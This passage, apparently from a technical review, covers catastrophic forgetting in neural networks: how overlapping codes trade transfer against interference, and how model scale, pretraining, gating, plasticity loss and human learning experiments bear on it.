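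Output embeddings contribute much less to forgetting when the new text uses familiar vocabulary. When two models learned to follow instructions in English, freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feedforward networks prevented 28% and 40%. In the experiments on sparse memory finetuning, LoRA changed only attention and feedforward weights, but the NaturalQuestions score still fell by 71%, so forgetting can occur even when the output embeddings stay fixed. The spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues studied is another reason not to treat every drop in a model's score as lost knowledge.

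### The effects of scale and pretraining

Larger models might forget less because they have more room for separate codes, and Han and colleagues' results seem at first to support this. The table shows how much each model's loss on old text rose after training on 40 million tokens of Korean. The first four rows are for models from Pythia, a family that comes in different sizes.

| Model | New tokens per parameter | Rise in loss | Rise with larger ε |
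|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.099 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.027 | 1.14 | 0.69 |

The largest models forgot least, but they also received the fewest new tokens relative to their size. In a longer run, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss had risen by 0.04 after 40 million tokens and by 0.08 after 160 million. Han and colleagues conclude that greater size delays forgetting but does not prevent it. Size also explains little of the difference between model families. OLMo 2 forgot more than twice as much as a Pythia model of similar size. In Ning and colleagues' tests on TRACE without protection, Gemma 2 lost 0.185 points per task, while Llama 3.1, which is almost the same size, lost 0.051.

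Pretraining might also separate codes, as Hetherington reported for small networks in the 1990s. Faber and colleagues' method worked much better in pretrained image networks. On CIFAR-100, it scored 12 points above the best standard method in a pretrained network, but 8 points below the best standard method in a network trained from scratch. The two networks had different designs, so pretraining may not explain the difference.

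Pretraining alone offered little protection in the same tests. Without replay or any other protection, the pretrained network finished with 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the network trained from scratch finished with 8.4%. Both had forgotten nearly everything except the last of ten tasks. The pretrained network's codes may still have separated the old classes, because Lanzillotta and colleagues found that forgetting in pretrained networks occurs almost entirely in the read-out.

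None of these experiments measured whether codes overlap less in larger models or after pretraining. The Pythia models would suit such a test. Researchers could record each model's codes for English and Korean text, train models of every size on the same number of tokens per parameter, and check whether models with less overlap forget less.

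## What separation costs in plasticity and generalisation

Overlap between codes lets new learning damage old answers, but it also lets old learning help with new ones. In the interference formula, a training step on one input changes the output for another by an amount that depends on the overlap and on the error being corrected. If both outputs are too low, raising one also raises the other, and both improve. If one is too low and the other too high, correcting one makes the other worse. If the codes do not overlap, a step on one input leaves the other's output unchanged, so it neither helps nor harms it.

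### Transfer and forgetting from the same shared units

Suppose a network with read-out weights of zero is trained to output 1 for the code (1, 1, 0, 0). Its weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so a new input with the code (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 0.5. Before any training on the new input, the network's error is 0.5 if the correct output is 1 and 1.5 if it is −1, whereas an untrained network's error would be 1 in either case. If the new input had the code (0, 0, 1, 1), the output would be 0 and the earlier learning would make no difference.

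Learning the new answer then changes the old output. If the new target is 1, only half of the correction remains, and the old output rises from 1 to 1.25. If the new target is −1, the old output falls from 1 to 0.25.

The same calculation works for any amount of sharing. Let s be the share of active units that the two codes have in common, and let b be the new target, either 1 or −1. Then

transfer = 1 − (b − s)² = s · (2b − s)

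forgetting = s² · (b − s)²

Transfer is how far the squared error on the new input falls below that of an untrained network. Forgetting is the squared error on the old input after the network has learned the new one.

| Share of units in common (s) | Transfer, same answer | Forgetting, same answer | Transfer, opposite answer | Forgetting, opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
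| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.04 | −0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.06 | −1.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.04 | −2.06 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 4 |

When the old and new answers agree, forgetting is worst when their codes share a moderate number of units. With few shared units, new learning hardly disturbs the old answer, and with nearly all units shared, there is almost no error to correct. When the answers conflict, sharing more units increases both the error and its effect on the old answer, so forgetting keeps growing. French's mavericks, who voted like one party but belonged to the other, are an example of such a conflict.

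### Similar features and similar answers

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived formulas of this form for whole tasks. In the model, a few hidden factors generate both the inputs and the correct outputs. Two tasks can differ in how the factors produce the input, or in how they produce the output. Feature similarity, ρ_a, measures agreement in the first respect and read-out similarity, ρ_b, in the second. A linear network that learns one task and then the other has

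transfer = ρ_a · (2ρ_b − ρ_a)

retention = 1 − ρ_a² · (1 − 2ρ_a·ρ_b + ρ_a²)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than an untrained network's. If ρ_a is s and ρ_b is b, these match the formulas for two inputs.

Transfer and retention are worst when familiar inputs need new answers. If ρ_a is 1 and ρ_b is 0.25, both are −0.5, even though the tasks are positively related in both respects. New inputs that need familiar answers are harmless, but the network gains nothing from its earlier learning. For a given ρ_b, transfer is highest when ρ_a equals ρ_b. When ρ_a is higher than ρ_b, earlier learning makes the network respond strongly to the new inputs, and too many of those responses are wrong.

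Under the formula, forgetting peaks at intermediate feature similarity only if ρ_b is above about 0.94. When the answers are less similar than that, forgetting rises with feature similarity.

Hiratani tested the predictions on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer. Scrambling the pixels while keeping the outputs the same gave high retention and no transfer. When the pixels stayed the same and the outputs changed, retention and transfer were both negative. These results support the earlier criticism that permuted MNIST is too easy a test for separate codes.

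Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, reached a similar result without assuming anything about how the data arise. For very wide networks with one shared read-out, a simplified version of their theory gives

forgetting = 2 · (γ_RF − γ_rule)

Here γ_RF measures how much the two tasks rely on the same features, and γ_rule measures how similarly they use them. When each task has one example and the codes have equal length, the expression reduces to the formula for two inputs.

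They checked the formula with sequences of photographs labelled 1, −1 or 0, varying how many photographs recurred and how many labels flipped, and it predicted forgetting accurately. A third measure, of how much the tasks' features overlapped regardless of the answers, did not. This helps explain why activation overlap, which also ignores the answers, gave inconsistent results in Ashley and colleagues' comparison of optimisers.

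### Re-using old units or activating new ones

In those models the code is fixed, or nearly so. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied a student network that also learns its hidden layer. Two fixed teacher networks, each with one hidden unit, generated the correct answers for two tasks. The student had two hidden units, enough to learn both tasks perfectly, and a separate read-out for each task. They measured the similarity of the tasks as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' incoming weights.

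Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. Just after the switch, students whose tasks were more similar did better on the new one. Later, only students with nearly unrelated tasks learned the second task fully. The others got stuck, although a student with random initial weights would have learned it without trouble. Transfer from re-using old units can therefore speed up early learning but eventually leave the network worse off.

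Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the forgetting to individual units. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark about people who own only a hammer and treat everything as a nail. After the first task, one of the student's units has specialised and the other is almost inactive. What happens next depends on the second task:

- If it is nearly the same, the student re-uses the specialised unit, which hardly has to change.
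- If it is unrelated, the student activates the idle unit and leaves the specialised one mostly alone.
- If it is somewhat similar, the student does both. It pulls the specialised unit part of the way towards the new task and uses the idle unit for the rest, which damages the first task most.

To look for the same pattern in images, they trained a network to tell apart two classes of clothing and then, as a second task, trained it on blends of those pictures with others. They measured a unit's importance by silencing it and recording how much the error rose. Performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two units, and those units tended to matter more for the second task when it was more similar to the first.

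The mechanism also predicts how well remedies for forgetting will work. With a very strong EWC penalty, the student's error curves became nearly the same at every level of task similarity, as if it learned each second task with a fresh unit. Replaying an old example alongside every new one did much better than EWC when the tasks were nearly identical or unrelated, but worse over a range of intermediate similarity. In that range, resetting the student to random weights and training it on both tasks gave better results on both than continuing from its learned weights.

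### Tests on photographs

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) had already found evidence of the peak in larger image networks. They trained networks on two classes of photographs, then on blends of old and new images. Accuracy on the old classes fell most when old images made up about 10% to 20% of the blend. Blends with more old images also work like replay, which is a simpler explanation for part of this curve. The peak's low position makes sense if the tasks were already fairly similar, and Lee and colleagues point out that image datasets generally are, because they share features such as edges.

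Ramasesh and colleagues also found that whether similar or dissimilar classes cause more forgetting can depend on what the network learned first. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost on its first ImageNet task after learning ten new classes.

| First task | Second task | Loss on animals | Loss on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Other animals | 8.9 | |
| Animals | Objects | 18.3 | |
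| Objects | Other objects | | 28.8 |
| Objects | Animals | | 37.2 |
| Animals and objects | Other animals | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Animals and objects | Other objects | 20.6 | 23.3 |

A similar second task did less damage in the first four rows, but in the last two, the classes most like the new ones were forgotten more. Their explanation is that a network trained only on animals hasn't been trained to code objects differently, so its codes for the two overlap heavily even though the correct answers differ. A network trained on both has already separated them, so learning new animals mostly disrupts what it learned about the old ones. The reversal on ImageNet is only two or three points, about the size of the error margins, but the same pattern appeared in their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests.

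In a further experiment that changed the overlap more directly, the network learned aeroplanes and cars, then deer and dogs. Adding an "other" category of miscellaneous photographs to the first task made the network's codes for the two tasks less alike, and it forgot less. This result agrees with the theory, though the extra photographs could also have improved the features in other ways.

### What random gates give up

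Hiratani's model quantifies the downside of context-dependent gating, which silences a different random set of units for each task. If a share α of the units stays active, gating replaces ρ_a with α · ρ_a in both formulas. The table shows scores averaged over all combinations of feature and read-out similarity from 0 to 1.

| Share of units active | Average transfer | Average retention |
|---|---|---|
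| 100% | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Silencing a quarter of the units improves both scores, because it weakens misleading transfer more than useful transfer. Silencing 80% nearly eliminates forgetting but halves transfer. When the answers are at least as similar as the features, any silencing reduces transfer.

In this model, sparsity without task-specific gates changed neither transfer nor retention. Hiratani applied the same threshold to the inputs of both tasks, which silenced the weaker inputs. This is another case in which sparse codes did not separate tasks, though the model has far more inputs than hidden factors and Hiratani does not rule out benefits in other settings.

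The model also shows that a network can keep old knowledge without losing transfer. An exact version of EWC's penalty, which accounts for how weights act together, gave nearly perfect retention unless the tasks' features were identical, and it left transfer unchanged. Every unit stays active, so the new task starts with all the old knowledge, and the penalty blocks only the combinations of weight changes that would alter old answers. EWC itself treats each weight separately, which made it much less reliable in the theory, but in the digit experiment it performed almost as well as a fuller version of the penalty. Hiratani suggests this was because activity in the hidden layer was sparse, which would also fit how well SDMLP worked with EWC.

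### How dense a code should be

Generalisation matters within a task too. A network should respond similarly to noisy versions of the same input but differently to different inputs that resemble each other. In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization-Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) analysed how the density of a code affects its ability to meet both demands in layers of units with random incoming connections. The best density depended on the task, but it was close to 10% in all the realistic cases they examined.

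The approximation from the fruit fly theorem shows why the best density lies between the extremes. If a share p of units is active for each input, two inputs with similarity s share about p^(1−s) of their active units. Suppose two noisy versions of one input have a similarity of 0.9, and two different inputs have a similarity of 0.5.

| Share of units active | Shared by two versions of one input | Shared by two different inputs | Difference |
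|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 71% | 23 points |
| 10% | 79% | 32% | 48 points |
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 53 points |
| 0.01% | 40% | 1% | 39 points |

A dense code represents different inputs too similarly, while a very sparse one starts to represent two versions of the same input as different. In this example, the difference is largest when about 2% of units are active. That figure ignores chance variation, which favours denser codes because it is larger when few units are active. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* cites a computational study in which responses varied more from trial to trial when fewer than 10% of cells were active.

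An odour activates 5–10% of Kenyon cells, which is close to Barak and colleagues' figure. SDMLP with 1,000 units, however, performed best on CIFAR-100 when only 1% of them were active. Barak and colleagues did not analyse a sequence of tasks, where protecting old answers is a further reason to keep codes sparse. The best density may therefore be lower for continual learning than for a single task.

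### The same trade-off in people

Holton, Braun and colleagues (*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, 2025) gave the same sequence of tasks to about 300 people and to a matching network for each person. Learners had to remember where each of six plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. In the first task, the same angle, such as 120° clockwise, separated every plant's two locations. The second task used six new plants and kept the angle the same for one group, changed it by 30° for another and changed it by 180° for the third. All learners then returned to the original plants.

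People and networks both did better at the start of the second task when its rule was more similar to the first. Back on the first task, networks in the 30° group wrongly used the new rule, while those in the 180° group returned to the old one. The effect was weaker in people, with the 30° group on average about 20 percentage points more likely than the 180° group to use the new rule. That comparison left out people who had failed to learn the second task, 21 in the 30° group and 7 in the 180° group. If many of them had kept using the first rule, including them would have reduced the difference.

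The networks coded the two tasks along the same directions when the rules were similar and along separate directions when the rules were opposite. The 30° group therefore had the most harmful combination, overlapping codes with slightly different answers for the two tasks.

People also differed. Those whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers" applied one rule to all the plants. They learned the second task faster and were better at predicting winter positions they had never seen, but they suffered more interference. The "splitters" avoided interference and remembered individual plants better, but they transferred and generalised poorly.

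Changing only the size of a network's initial weights reproduced both patterns. With small initial weights, the hidden layer learns a compact code that reflects the structure of the task (the rich regime), and these networks behaved like lumpers. With large initial weights, the hidden layer hardly changes and most learning happens in the read-out (the lazy regime), and these networks behaved like splitters. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar contrast between two models of how neurons could code a task. In one, neurons code random mixtures of the task's variables, which are easy to tell apart but generalise poorly. In the other, the codes are simpler and more structured, so they generalise better but are harder to tell apart.

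Similarity between tasks does not always help people at the start. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, trained 54 volunteers on two alternating tasks. The volunteers predicted whether a seed would grow, using amounts of sun and water in one task and the seed's position on a map in the other. For half of the volunteers, the same rule linked the two features to the outcome in both tasks. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, this group did worse during training, averaging 60% correct compared with 67% for the other group.

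In brain recordings, the group with matching rules began with similar activity patterns for the two tasks. These patterns moved apart with practice as the gap in accuracy shrank, which suggests that the similarity contributed to the gap. Both sets of features were on the screen in every trial, so a shared code may have made it harder to ignore the irrelevant set. Holton and colleagues' learners saw one plant at a time, so they had no irrelevant set to ignore. By the final test the groups did about equally well on new examples, so separating the tasks did not noticeably hurt generalisation.

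### Running out of room

Separation also uses up units. If every task needs 50 units of its own, a layer of 1,000 is full after 20 tasks. A method that freezes half of the remaining free weights after each task has about 3% of its weights free after five tasks.

Loxley's dragonfly tracker reached this limit between 8 and 16 tasks when it worked from raw pixels. Because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 separate networks, each network had too few units and could not learn from the others' rotated digits.

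Shan and colleagues found a more abrupt failure in networks that protect their hidden weights. Each task had its own read-out, and an extremely strong penalty kept changes to the hidden layer as small as possible. The outcome depended on the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units, which they call the load:

- Below a load of 1, a new read-out can fit the new task without any change to the hidden layer. The network forgets nothing and usually generalises, though it fails as the load approaches 1.
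- Above 1, the hidden layer has to change. At first it changes only in ways that the old read-out ignores. The network still forgets nothing and fits its new training examples perfectly, but its answers to other examples of the new task are useless.
- Above a critical load, the changes reach the old answers. The network partly forgets the old task and can generalise on the new one.

The critical load is 1/γ², where γ measures the tasks' overall similarity. It is about 1.4 for γ = 0.84 and about 3.7 for γ = 0.52. With 1,000 hidden units and the less similar pair, the network could therefore generalise on the second task if it had well under 1,000 examples per task or more than about 3,700, but not in between. For unrelated tasks, γ is zero and the critical load is infinite, so the network cannot generalise at any load above 1. The theory describes the limit of very strong protection, and a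 weaker penalty would allow more change. But it shows that a network can retain the first task perfectly, and even fit the second task's training data perfectly, yet completely fail to generalise on the second task.

A larger layer has more room for separate codes. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that networks with more units per layer forget less, and Lee and colleagues summarise their work as showing an advantage for shallower networks too. However, doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them. Wider networks also tend towards the lazy regime, which Mirzadeh and colleagues examined as one possible explanation for the reduced forgetting. Some of the retention may therefore come from learning fewer new features, as it did in Holton and colleagues' splitters.

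The evidence on network depth is conflicting. In Shan and colleagues' very wide networks, more layers reduced forgetting after one new task, because the tasks relied less on the same features in the top layer. This advantage shrank over long sequences of tasks, as forgetting kept accumulating for longer in the deeper networks.

### Networks that stop learning without any protection

Methods that protect units stop those units from learning, but ordinary networks can also lose the ability to learn when nothing protects their weights. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart two classes of ImageNet photographs. They tested the networks only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower the scores. In one set of runs, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task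 to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network without hidden layers.

Over long training, many units became dead, the weights grew, and the codes of the remaining units became less varied. Sparse networks can lose units in the same way, as SDMLP did under some optimisers, but these networks did not use a top-k rule. The remedy was continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random weights to a few units that contribute little.

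This remedy could undermine separate codes. A unit that only an earlier task uses contributes nothing while the network learns a later one, so a rule based on recent activity may erase it. Using the method with separate codes would require some record of which idle units hold old knowledge. Dohare and colleagues' tests did not raise this problem because they did not require the network to remember earlier tasks.

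Dead units also explain only part of plasticity loss, so keeping units alive is necessary for learning but does not guarantee it. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2023) found that plasticity often declines even without dead units, and linked the decline to changes in how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024) identified several independent causes and found that treating any one of them was not always enough. Combining weight decay with layer normalisation, which keeps the activity in each layer on a standard scale, worked well.

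### Matching overlap to similarity

If shared units help when tasks agree and harm when they conflict, a network should share units only where the tasks agree. Flesch and colleagues make this point about people, using the example of a programmer who knows MATLAB and should not have to learn Python as if it were their first programming language. They call balancing useful transfer against interference a key unsolved problem in neuroscience and AI.

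Even with ordinary training, tasks can share simple features. In Ramasesh and colleagues' image networks, freezing the lowest layers after the first task hardly affected accuracy on the second. Forgetting was concentrated in the layers nearest the output, where codes for the first task moved into the directions that the second task used. Replay kept the two tasks in more separate directions in these layers, while EWC and synaptic intelligence let them share more features. Both approaches reduced forgetting, so tasks do not need fully separate codes in the upper layers.

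Gradient descent reuses old units according to how useful they are for the new task, even if this harms the old one, so somewhat similar tasks can cause forgetting. In Hiratani's adaptive gating, the network starts the second task by trying the first task's gates and measuring the error. The smaller the error, the more likely it is to keep those gates; otherwise it draws new ones. In the linear model, this raised average transfer with only a small loss of retention. On the digits, it also improved transfer when few units were active, especially for tasks with similar answers. The method needs labelled examples and a signal that the task has changed, and Hiratani tested it on only two tasks.

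A network can also learn its gates from the setting in which a task occurs. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* adds a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, to ordinary training. When the tasks come in separate blocks, the rule links each task signal to its own group of hidden units, and the network learns the second task without forgetting the first. The model also carries over some of the previous trial's task signal. If the tasks alternate, the signals mix and the groups separate less well, which matches the finding that people learned these tasks better in blocks. Flesch and colleagues expect such a rule to group tasks that occur in similar surroundings and separate those that do not. But two tasks in the same place may need opposite answers, so this grouping can be wrong.

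Tasks can share some parts without sharing everything. Flesch and colleagues suggest that brains divide tasks into reusable parts and keep each part separate. A cook who can knead dough for bread and make tomato sauce for spaghetti can combine the two skills to make a first pizza. In an experiment they review, people learned where to click for coloured shapes, with colour setting one coordinate and shape the other. During practice, one feature varied while the other stayed fixed, and people then had to place new combinations. Ordinary networks learned the practised examples perfectly but failed on the new ones. When a Hebbian step helped them learn about colour and shape independently, they succeeded and behaved much as people did. Because the task was built from two independent features, the result shows that a network can reuse separate parts when the parts are clear, but not how well it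 would find them in photographs or text.
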